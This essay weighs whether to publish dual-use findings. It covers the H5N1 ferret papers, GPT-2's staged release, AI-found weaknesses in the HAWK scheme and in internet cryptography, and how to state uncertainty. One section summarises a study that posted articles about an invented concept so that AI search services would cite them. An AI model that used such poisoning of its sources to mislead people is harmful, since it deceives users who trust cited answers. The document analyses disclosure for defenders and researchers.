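Experts can disagree by much more than this, even when they start from the same records. In 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk from laboratory work on influenza viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. US laboratories handling dangerous microbes had reported four worker infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak. This gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a global outbreak per laboratory per year, and they concluded that the work was too dangerous to do.

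Ron Fouchier, whose Rotterdam laboratory had done such work, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015). He calculated that an infection in his laboratory would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 3 million.

The infection record can explain only a little of this gap. None of the four reported infections involved a virus, which seems to favour Fouchier. But Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) replied that seeing no infections shows only that the rate is probably between zero and 3 divided by the number of laboratory-years. With 2,044 laboratory-years, the upper limit is 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% they had used, and it would be higher if only some of those laboratories worked with viruses. They added that accidental infections had occurred in laboratories in five other places, including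 Singapore and the United Kingdom, and that many accidents go unreported.

Most of the gap has to come from the precautions. According to Fouchier, staff work in pairs, handle the virus only inside closed cabinets, wear protective masks and have had a vaccine against the same strain. Vaccination also makes an infected worker less likely to pass the virus on. Five precautions that each stop nine accidents out of ten would reduce the risk 100,000-fold if they fail independently. If one tired worker or one faulty procedure can defeat several of them at once, the true reduction may be closer to a hundredfold. No laboratory has run long enough to show which figure is right, so an estimate of once in 33 billion years mainly reflects the assumption of independence.

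The estimates also cover different laboratories, since Lipsitch and Inglesby used the average record of many in the United States, while Fouchier described his own, which may well have been safer.

Both sides estimated the risk of doing the work, not the risk of publishing it, which had been disputed separately since 2011. Estimating the risk of publication would also require estimating how many more laboratories would take up the work after reading about it, and how careful they would be. If publication led to ten extra laboratory-years of work each year, with average American precautions, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures would imply an added risk of 0.1% to 1% a year. Fouchier's much lower figure would not apply, because it depends on his own precautions, which readers of his paper would not have to adopt. Neither calculation covered deliberate misuse, which would add to the risk.

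### Warnings without a probability

Public warnings often give less information than any of these estimates. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter on AI-enabled cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* summarised the letter as a warning that organisations had only months to prepare. The signatories urged everyone to fix their most dangerous weaknesses and asked AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents. However, they made no commitments of their own and set no deadlines.

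The warning may well be right, since GLM 5.3 came out the same month. But "months" could mean two or twenty, and a finder choosing between a 30-day and a 90-day embargo needs to know which. The signatories did not say how many attacks they expected, or how likely those attacks were. If hospitals and waterworks saw few attacks over the winter, the signatories could say that the danger was still coming or that their warning had worked. Some of them sell security products and so benefit from alarm, although that doesn't make the warning false.

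A checkable version might give a 60% chance that cyberattacks will interrupt patient care at 20 or more US hospitals between September 2026 and February 2027, compared with 8 in the six months before. (These numbers are invented.) It would also have to name the public record used to settle the question. Counting all attacks avoids an argument about whether the attackers used AI, which investigators often cannot establish.

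Anyone could then score the forecast, for example by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. A single score proves little, but a dozen forecasts from the same companies would show whether their warnings deserve more weight than a constant 50% guess.

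Preparation complicates the scoring, because a warning that people heed may prevent the event. The signatories could give two probabilities, one assuming hospitals carry on as before and another assuming most of them install critical fixes within, say, two weeks. They could also forecast something that hospitals' preparations hardly affect, such as how soon after a fix is released attackers first try the flaw on decoy servers. That forecast would also help finders plan a disclosure by estimating how long attackers take to act after publication.

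## Four decisions and the assumptions they rested on

The absence of a disaster does not prove that a decision to publish was right. Suppose that in 2012 one expert thought publishing a certain finding would add a 2% chance of disaster each year, and another thought it would add 0.1%. Fourteen years without a disaster would have a 75% chance on the first expert's estimate and a 99% chance on the second's. Someone who initially found the two equally credible should, after those fourteen years, give the second estimate a probability of only 57%.

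A disaster would not prove the decision wrong either, since the attackers might have had the knowledge anyway. Some harm, such as a spy agency reading messages it recorded years ago, also leaves no trace. It is therefore more useful to look at what people assumed when they decided, whether they admitted how unsure they were, and which assumptions could be checked against later evidence.

### Influenza, 2011 to 2012

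In 2011 two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent one to *Nature*. Wild H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of the patients with a confirmed infection. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should print the papers in full.

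In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. It described the possible harm as unusually large but did not estimate its probability.

The recommendation assumed that some people could follow the methods but not devise them, the group in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". Critics thought few such people existed. The laboratory techniques were standard, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in September 2011, so a competent virologist knew that the work was possible. They also thought an amateur would fail even with the full paper. Hong and colleagues' trial with novices later gave some support to the point about amateurs, but the board was worried about trained virologists.

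People disagreed less about who needed the details. Laboratories that monitor bird flu wanted to know which mutations to look for in samples from farms and patients, and vaccine researchers wanted to test their products. Countries that supplied virus samples also expected to see the results, and Fouchier's virus came from an Indonesian sample. The board wanted these groups to receive the details privately, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified, and US rules on exports and public records made it hard to create one. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, mostly flu researchers and public health officials, who concluded that full publication after a delay would do more good than partial publication.

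The mutations described in the papers could also arise naturally. Flu viruses mutate constantly, and some strains in wild and farmed birds already had some of these mutations. Nobody knew whether the rest would take years or centuries to appear, or whether they ever would.

At the end of March the board met again to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died, and that the virus spread less easily than the 2009 pandemic flu. Kawaoka's virus, a hybrid with most of its genes from the 2009 flu, did not kill ferrets either. The board now said the papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable dangerous misuse, and that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance.

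This new information mainly reduced the estimated consequences of misuse. The board learned little from it about who could use the methods, which were still in the papers. Ferrets are also an imperfect guide to how deadly a virus would be in people. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained in a letter to the government that the organisers' choice of agenda and speakers favoured publication.

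The two statements gave the public a poor idea of how uncertain the board was. The 12 to 6 vote was more informative because it showed that a third of the members still objected after seeing the same evidence as the rest. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

There is no known case of anyone using the papers to cause harm, which is weak evidence for the reason given above. There is better evidence that defenders had a use for this kind of knowledge, because public health agencies check new bird flu samples for mutations that help the virus adapt to mammals. Finding one is a reason to do more tests, but it doesn't reliably predict how the virus will behave, because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus. We also can't know whether private sharing would have brought the same benefit, because no one set it up.

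### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an AI model that continues any text a user gives it. The company released a small version but withheld the full one because it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. OpenAI said of this decision, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss the policy again in six months.

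The plan assumed that a delay would keep the model from people who could misuse it but not build it, that researchers would use the time to study the risks and work on detection, and that others would need at least several months to catch up. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. Its report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes what the company and its research partners found. In one partner's survey, people rated how credible the model's texts were.

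| Release in 2019 | Size of the model (parameters) | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion (full model) | 6.91 |

By this measure, the model released in August already had more than three quarters of the full model's improvement over the May model. Continuing to withhold the full model after August therefore kept back little that a propagandist would have noticed.

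OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse and found people discussing it, but most seemed to lack the skills to carry it out, and the discussion faded after a few months. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the first announcement had prompted much of the discussion, so the decision to withhold the model may have attracted some of the people it was meant to hinder. Monitoring forums could reveal little about governments, which had the skills and would not have discussed their plans in public.

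The detection work produced a tool that recognised about 95% of texts from the full model. OpenAI did not consider this good enough to use alone. For example, if 1% of the posts on a website came from the model and the tool also wrongly flagged 5% of human posts, only about 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written.

Outsiders caught up at about the time OpenAI had planned to review its policy. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had built a model of the same size, but after talking to OpenAI and others he decided not to release it. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own version, which had cost about $50,000 in computing. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It still withheld its full model until 5 November, 75 days after anybody could first download a similar one.

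So the episode was a fair test of pace, showing that a capable group without inside knowledge needed about six months and a modest budget, and that persuasion could stop one such group but not all of them. It showed little about what attackers would have done with the full model in February, because nobody could observe that. The lack of visible misuse of the 774-million version suggests that the full model would not have caused much harm either, since the two were almost equally convincing. If so, the delay prevented little harm and had only small drawbacks.

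The original fear had some basis. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its newer models, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience by using them. GPT-2's harmless release is therefore weak evidence that releasing a better model would be harmless.

### HAWK, July 2026

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it for a set of standards meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes if anyone built one large enough. Expert reviewers had studied HAWK for two years when Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours.

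Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack, which effectively halves the length of HAWK's keys. For a small version of the scheme, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, that cuts the time from about 585 years to less than five minutes. The larger versions intended for real use remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their old security, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

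Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published everything, including working code, on 28 July. Because no product used HAWK, attackers had hardly anything to break into. In the expected-harm model above, the harm from every option is proportional to L, the yearly harm while all systems are exposed. If L is 0.01 instead of 100 and the rediscovery rate is 20% a year, the expected harm is about 0.018 units for secrecy, 0.007 for immediate publication and 0.004 for coordinated disclosure. Anthropic could have misjudged the rediscovery rate by a factor of 20, or misjudged attackers' skills, without noticeably changing the expected harm of publishing.

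Secrecy was the only option that could eventually have done serious harm. If NIST had approved HAWK and manufacturers had built it into their products, L would have grown every year. Publishing before anyone depends on a scheme avoids the slow migration that makes cryptographic weaknesses hard to fix.

Publishing still rested on one assumption, that the attack would not work on schemes already in use. Anthropic explained that the attack exploits a symmetry specific to HAWK's mathematics and does not affect the other candidates or lattice cryptography in general, the family HAWK belongs to. Other researchers could check this because they had the full paper. Publishing may also have helped attackers by showing that about $100,000 of computing and a researcher who did not specialize in lattices were enough to produce such a result. That might encourage a spy agency to try the same approach on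 a more valuable target.

Later evidence supports the finding itself. PostQuantum.com (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the finding was published. The defenders could respond this quickly because no users had to install anything.

### Internet cryptography, December 2026

In the post about HAWK, Anthropic asked how researchers should react if an AI model found an attack with immediate real-world effects. Within months it faced a situation closer to that one. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

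The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not named any algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The remedy is to move to NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and, according to the companies, do not share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. They had expected to need several more years.

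Anthropic had handled another discovery quite differently that same week. On 30 November it published a theoretical attack on the type of lattice mathematics behind the new standards. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the company had first shown the work to the government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, judged that the attack would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use. Anthropic could publish the attack because nobody can carry it out today, which is nearly the same reason it could publish the HAWK attack.

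The government's warning came two days later without details, so readers could not tell whether it concerned this attack. Otto (2026) linked the two in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Readers who did the same might have concluded that the government was urging people to adopt the standards that the AI had weakened. The companies did not publicly rule this out until 5 December.

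### How urgent the threat is

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the US government's own, issued a press release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director published a calmer joint statement. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, also commented.

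| Who | Main audience | How they described the threat | What they advised or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA alone | Operators and suppliers of classified and military systems | "a significant threat", taken together with quantum computing | "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum standards |
| The three US agencies | Industry and the public | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | Upgrade "expeditiously" |
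| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Organisations in general | No immediate threat | Faster migration for sensitive systems, and a "measured approach" for most users |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | The public | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | Follow the NSA's steps; their own systems move by mid-2027 |

These descriptions differ less than they seem to, because they could all be true. A threat that is not both immediate and widespread could still be immediate or widespread. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, suggests that the attack may be barely practical, so only a few rich organisations could afford it now. The companies denied an immediate threat "to the public", but an embassy or an army could still face one. The NSA's "significant threat" refers to the new discoveries and quantum computing combined, so it gives no separate estimate for either.

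The audiences also have different needs. A military supplier may be choosing equipment that will stay in use for decades, so an attack that becomes practical in 2032 is already urgent. Most people can do little except install updates. It was reasonable to word the message differently for each audience, but publishing both versions on the same day encouraged people to choose the one they preferred. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, found that people took the NSA's announcement to mean that all cryptography was broken, that everything was fine, or that it depended. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the companies' later wording as a strong sign that no collapse was imminent.

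None of the statements included what an attack would cost, when it might become practical or how likely that was. The reader also has to trust the authors, although *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's technical chief, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid. His confirmation is useful evidence that the weakness is real, but not of how large it is.

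### Guessing the algorithm

The authorities had to tell defenders what to replace, and this gave everyone else a clue. In its guidance, the NSA asked operators to look for several algorithms, including elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Elliptic curves are mathematical objects used to secure many web connections. Within hours Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concluded that the most common curves, which use 256-bit numbers, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

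Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident about what the same list implied. The NSA's earlier guidance already called for P-384, so the smaller curves would have been missing from the approved list with or without a new attack. int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, collected more reactions. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi raised a similar objection, noting that the NSA had dropped the 256-bit curve P-256 a decade ago, but the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Google's Chrome team also announced that from 15 March 2027 it would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to the authorities that vouch for websites.

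Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" in a special sense. They call a cipher broken if an attack needs less work than its designers promised, even if the attack is far beyond any computer. An attacker should need about 2^128 steps to defeat P-256. An attack needing 2^100 steps would be a major mathematical result but useless to a thief, while a government could carry out one needing 2^60. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (Schneier, 2026), published two days before the NSA's warning, he had already stressed that a publishable result can be far from an attack on real traffic.

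If the guesses are right, keeping the algorithm's name secret protected users for less than a day, and if they are wrong, many people are now hurrying to replace the wrong algorithm. Either way, the name seems harder to keep secret than the method, because every useful instruction to defenders narrows down which algorithm it could be. The PHP case showed the same weakness in partial disclosure, although a software flaw is surely easier to reconstruct from a hint than a mathematical attack on a well-studied curve.

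### What two separate discoveries imply

The most important public clue about pace is that two companies found weaknesses separately. This suggests that others with similar models will find some too. But the companies did not say whether they had found the same ones.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one lab found a weaknesses, the other found b, and c of these were the same, the estimated total is

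a × b / c.

Suppose each lab found four. If all four matched, the estimated total would be four, and another lab of equal ability would probably find any one of them. If only one matched, the estimate would be 16, and another such lab would have about a 25% chance of finding any particular one. The formula assumes independent searches, but two models that learned from the same mathematical literature will probably find more of the same things than they would by chance, which would make the estimate too low.

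However, a low overlap would not make secrecy much safer. An attacker who wants to read messages protected by an algorithm can use any sufficiently good attack on it, not just Anthropic's. If each of 16 weaknesses has a 10% chance of discovery in a year and the discoveries are independent, the chance that someone finds at least one is 81%. The relevant rediscovery rate is therefore the rate at which others find any such attack on the algorithm.

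The rate can't be calculated without the missing dates. If the first discovery was in September 2026 and other labs are six months behind, they would catch up in March 2027, possibly before Anthropic and OpenAI finish their own migration. If the other labs are three years behind, they would catch up in September 2029, when most of the web could have moved but perhaps not the US government. An executive order requires the most important federal systems to change how they agree on keys by 2030 and how they sign by 2031, according to Matishak and Martin, while Otto gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal transition. The lags found for software attacks help little here, partly because they are measured from a model's release, and these models are still unreleased.

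### The case for secrecy during migration

A published method would reach every attacker at once, long before defenders had replaced the affected algorithms. In its guidance, the NSA asks operators to identify the equipment they cannot update and decide what to do first. Attackers might also improve a published method. If the attack is now so expensive that only a few organisations could use it, as Valsorda suspects, a few clever improvements could make it affordable to criminals.

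How much secrecy helps depends on what the cryptography protects. The NSA warned that adversaries are already recording encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. If secrecy delays attackers from finding the method by two years, it protects a recorded message that loses its value within a month, but it only delays the exposure of a medical file that has to stay private for 30 years. A forged signature, by contrast, is useful only while systems still accept the old algorithm, so an embargo that lasts until they stop accepting it could prevent the harm completely. Valsorda points out that phasing out the old algorithm takes a long time, since a system stays vulnerable until it no longer trusts any of the old keys.

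### The case for more detail

Christopher Soghoian, who writes about security and surveillance policy, argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that people are panicking because they lack solid information, and that panic is an expensive way to carry out major upgrades. For example, Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed, called the matter "a big deal" and said people should assume it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves. RSA is another widely used algorithm, and the NSA's guidance still accepts larger versions of RSA as a temporary measure. Someone who followed Prince would therefore replace far more, and far sooner, than someone who followed the NSA.

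Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST rather than the NSA represent it in public. The NSA gains intelligence from weak cryptography abroad, so outsiders have reason to want a second opinion on how long a weakness should stay secret. He also doubts that the US government weighs both options evenly in its procedure for deciding whether to exploit a flaw or have it fixed.

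Moving quickly also has risks. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the advice because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. A hybrid connection reduces this risk by combining an old algorithm with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. This makes it a sensible choice for someone who does not know which algorithm to trust. Valsorda notes that the NSA now permits such hybrids, which it previously recommended against, because they are the most widely available solution.

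The arguments for detail mostly support naming the algorithms and giving a rough cost of attack, not publishing the method. A bank could use that information to decide whether to replace its P-256 keys this winter or next year. Confirming the names would help attackers concentrate their efforts, but it would help them less now that so many of them must have read the same guesses.

### Whether to slow the research

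Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography is strong because people have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway because nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a handful of labs. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The two AI companies cited her argument the next day to defend their own testing.

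Her argument is strongest against a permanent halt by one side. If American labs stop looking and a foreign one continues, the weakness is still there and defenders lose their warning. Her argument is weaker against a short pause, which could help just by delaying a discovery, since two years could be enough to complete much of the migration. The length of the delay depends on how much of the progress comes from the labs that pause, and on whether others learn from their results or steal their models. A pause could also do harm by keeping those labs from finding a weakness in a replacement algorithm before everyone adopts it.

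The labs had already begun to hold back. int08h quotes a report in *The Information* that OpenAI's research chief told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. In a 7 December update to his article, Soghoian cited a Reuters report that the NSA had shut down AI cryptography research at the labs and proposed rules for future work. He considers such a ban unwise and expects it to fail. Anthropic and OpenAI are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could hinder independent cryptographers who want to check whether the official reassurance is justified.

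It may never be possible to tell how much harm the secrecy prevented, because an attacker who can read recorded messages has no reason to say so. But some of the assumptions should become testable. If the companies publish the methods, outsiders can calculate what an attack would have cost in December 2026 and compare it with the claim that there was no immediate threat. If an independent researcher publishes an attack on the same algorithm first, the date will set an upper limit on how long the secret could have lasted.

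## How to state the uncertainty

Outsiders can check a publication decision only if the people who made it wrote down their assumptions. Researchers with dual-use findings seldom do. Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models, published between 2019 and 2024, and found that 41 did not discuss ethics. Only 37% mentioned possible misuse. None reported coordinated disclosure, probably in part because many researchers had tested old models or ones they had trained themselves. Researchers who did discuss misuse disagreed about the basics, with some who had developed defences writing that nobody could misuse their work and another team warning that attackers could study its defence to find a way around it.

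### What two papers assume about misuse

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a more careful statement. The paper studies AI search, in which a chatbot looks up web pages and writes an answer that cites them. The researchers invented a concept and posted articles about it on sites where ordinary people can publish. Within a week, 8 of 10 AI search services cited the articles. The finding helps the services find their weak points, but it also shows manipulators where to post.

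Liu and colleagues defend publication with claims about attackers, defenders and the pace of their race. They give no range for any of the three and do not say what would prove their claims wrong, so the last column of the table below contains suggestions.

| Quantity | Claim | Evidence in the paper | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker capability | Manipulators can already buy or observe the know-how | Adverts from 13 marketing companies and one purchase | A rise in successful manipulation by newcomers after publication |
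| Defender responsiveness | The results are "likely to be more valuable to defenders" | Six of the ten services acknowledged a private report | Most services still citing an invented concept a year later |
| Pace | The threat is "already commercialized" | The same adverts and purchase | Sellers who cannot say which sites AI search prefers |

The purchase is good evidence that the service exists. For $14, a seller placed 13 posts on five sites within 28 minutes, and the AI search service Doubao cited one of them within the hour. But the paper also contains measurements that sellers may not have. For example, one article on a site that AI search favours had a greater effect than over 20 posts elsewhere. Four of the five sites the seller used were favoured, so the seller may already have known this, or may just post on large sites.

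The claim about defenders has the weakest support. Liu and colleagues suggested several countermeasures but tested none, and the six services said only that they would consider the findings in future work. The team limited the help to attackers by withholding its templates for writing the posts.

Davis and colleagues give a shorter example in their guide for security researchers, about a tool that finds flaws in the network software of small devices. They name two risks. The first is that attackers could exploit the published flaws before anyone has patched them, which depends on how fast defenders are. The second is that attackers could use the tool to find zero-days in other products, which depends on how skilled the attackers are. Davis and colleagues estimate neither risk. Their example only illustrates how to identify the people affected, but a researcher who copied it would list the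 risks without knowing how large they are.

The guide also lists the research team among the people affected, because disclosure can bring legal trouble or damage a reputation. But disclosure can also bring rewards, and a team that judged its finding too dangerous to publish would lose a paper, so even honest researchers may find the case for publishing more convincing than an outsider would. A conference could reduce this bias by asking someone with nothing to gain to estimate the same quantities before seeing the team's figures, and then printing both sets.

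### Incredible certitude

The economist Charles Manski has a name for conclusions that look firm only because nobody has stated the assumptions beneath them. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, starts from a simple relationship:

assumptions + data → conclusions.

With the same data, stronger assumptions lead to stronger conclusions, but fewer people have reason to believe those conclusions. Manski's main example is the US Congressional Budget Office, which predicted in 2010 that a health care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, and newspapers repeated the figure as fact. For the following decade, the office gave only a "broad range", because changes in insurance and medical practice were too hard to predict. Manski points out that those changes could begin soon after the law passed, within the first decade.

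The claim that "attackers already know this technique" is often of the same kind. In the AI search study, four of the 13 companies advertised posting strategies for particular platforms. If we take such advertising as a sign that a company knows which sites work best, the share of companies that know still depends on our other assumptions.

| Assumption | Share of the 13 companies that know |
|---|---|
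| None | 0% to 100% |
| The adverts are truthful | 31% to 100% |
| The adverts are truthful, and any company that knew would advertise it | 31% |
| The adverts are truthful, and the other nine know but do not advertise it | 100% |

The last two rows contradict each other, and the adverts are compatible with either. Someone who writes that attackers already know is assuming the last row is true without saying so. The assumption matters because publication could help nine of the companies if the row above is true, but would help none if the last row is.

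Manski calls such assumptions nonrefutable because the available data cannot disprove them. An analyst who says, "I will maintain this assumption until it is proved wrong", can therefore keep it for ever. This is especially easy with assumptions about attackers, who rarely reveal what they know.

Manski blames false certainty on incentives, since scientists reward strong new findings and officials want a simple answer. In a story that he admits may be apocryphal, President Lyndon Johnson told an economist who had offered a range, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Manski doubts that officials need to be shielded from uncertainty, since surveys show that most ordinary people give sensible probabilities when asked. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), he later examined the excuses for false certainty and concluded that it has appeal in a few limited contexts at most.

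### Likelihood and confidence

Along with a range for each quantity, readers need to know how good the evidence behind it is. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how well the evidence supports that probability. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say "50%" with high confidence, but someone who says "50%" about an unfamiliar attack may only mean "I have no idea", and a single new fact could change that figure a lot.

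The US intelligence community and the UN's climate panel both have written rules for keeping likelihood and confidence separate. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, forbids analysts at all US intelligence agencies to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. It also requires them to state any assumption that an argument depends on, explain what follows if it is wrong and, where appropriate, name observations that would change the judgement. The climate panel's rules, set out by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, base confidence on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and on how far the evidence and the experts agree (low, medium or high).

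Both organisations also define their words for likelihood, but not in the same way.

| Word | US intelligence | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" to an intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. A finder can avoid this ambiguity by giving the number, which Mastrandrea and colleagues also prefer when there is enough information.

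The US National Intelligence University, in a paper written in 2019 and released later as NIU (2024), reported that analysts and their readers were still confused about confidence levels four years after the rule on separate sentences. Many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Likelihood and confidence are also not fully independent. It makes no sense to call an invasion almost certain with low confidence, because only strong evidence could justify "almost certain".

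Naming the kind of evidence, such as "the maker's own forecast", "records of 300 earlier flaws" or "a guess by two of us", is more useful to a reader than a label such as "moderate confidence". For each of the three quantities, the finder should give a range, the kind of evidence behind it, and an observation that would change it.

### How readers interpret the wording

A phrase such as "no immediate threat" leaves readers to decide how soon is immediate, who is under threat and how small a chance counts as none. After US agencies used similar words about internet cryptography in December 2026, Kobie (2026) wrote in *Confused by warnings?* that the NSA disagreed with its own government. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, while Bitcoin fell and shares in cybersecurity companies rose.

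Readers also bring their own sense of the stakes. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that people adjust the meaning of likelihood words to the size of the possible consequences, so "unlikely" may suggest one probability for a shower and another for a flood. A clearer statement would be "We see a 1% to 5% chance that criminals will carry out this attack before July 2027". (The numbers are invented.)

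Officials and scientists often avoid stating uncertainty because they fear losing the public's trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether this fear is justified in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a number, such as how many people in Britain were unemployed. Some saw only the number, some also saw a range, and others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who had written the report.

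The next table combines the results of the four online experiments. The effects are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Effect on trust in the number | Effect on trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate with a range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Estimate with a sentence in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the estimate of 3.9% made readers see the figure as less certain but did not measurably change their trust in it or in the statisticians.

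These results favour ranges over words, although the comparison is a little unfair because the sentence in words contained less information. Expressing uncertainty never increased trust, but in one experiment a range from 17,000 to 215,000 did not significantly reduce it when given with the central estimate of 116,000. The same range alone lowered trust by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

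All the numbers described the present or the past, and all the participants were in a British setting. Someone who has just learned that criminals may be able to break into their bank may react more strongly to a range than someone reading about unemployment.

### A model statement

In the earlier software flaw example, the finder thought the yearly rediscovery rate was equally likely to be 1% or 20%. The finders of such a flaw could publish the following statement, in which all the details are invented.

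> We told the maker about this flaw on 1 March. We will publish it with the fix, or on 29 June at the latest. We put the chance that someone else finds it within a year at 1% to 20%. The low figure is a guess based on the four months our search took, and the high figure comes from a 2017 study of duplicate bug reports. We have low confidence in this range because neither figure allows for current AI models. Recent records suggest that attacks will start between a few hours and five weeks after publication. The maker forecasts a fix within three months, but half of its users took four months to install its last fix. On these figures, silence would be safer if the yearly chance of rediscovery is below about 4%. We will publish early if attacks begin or somebody else reports the flaw. We also gain from publishing, because it gives us a conference paper.

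The 4% is a rounded break-even value from the expected-harm model, so readers can see that the decision could be wrong and which quantity they would have to dispute to show that it is. A central estimate might make the range more credible, as in the experiments, so the finders could add the average, 10.5%, as long as they still explain what follows at each end of the range.

A vague version of the same statement might read:

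> Others are unlikely to discover the flaw independently in the near term. Attackers may try to use it, but the maker is working on a fix and most users should be safe. We believe the benefits of publishing outweigh the risks.

No outcome could contradict the claim that someone else is "unlikely" to find the flaw in the "near term". "Unlikely" can mean any probability up to 45% if we combine the two official scales, and "near term" has no end date. If someone else found the flaw a month later, the authors could reply that they had never ruled it out.

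A falsely precise version has the opposite fault:

> Others will find this flaw at a rate of 4.5% a year. Attacks will begin 37 days after publication, and half of all users will install the fix within 126 days. Publishing with the fix will reduce expected harm by 21%.

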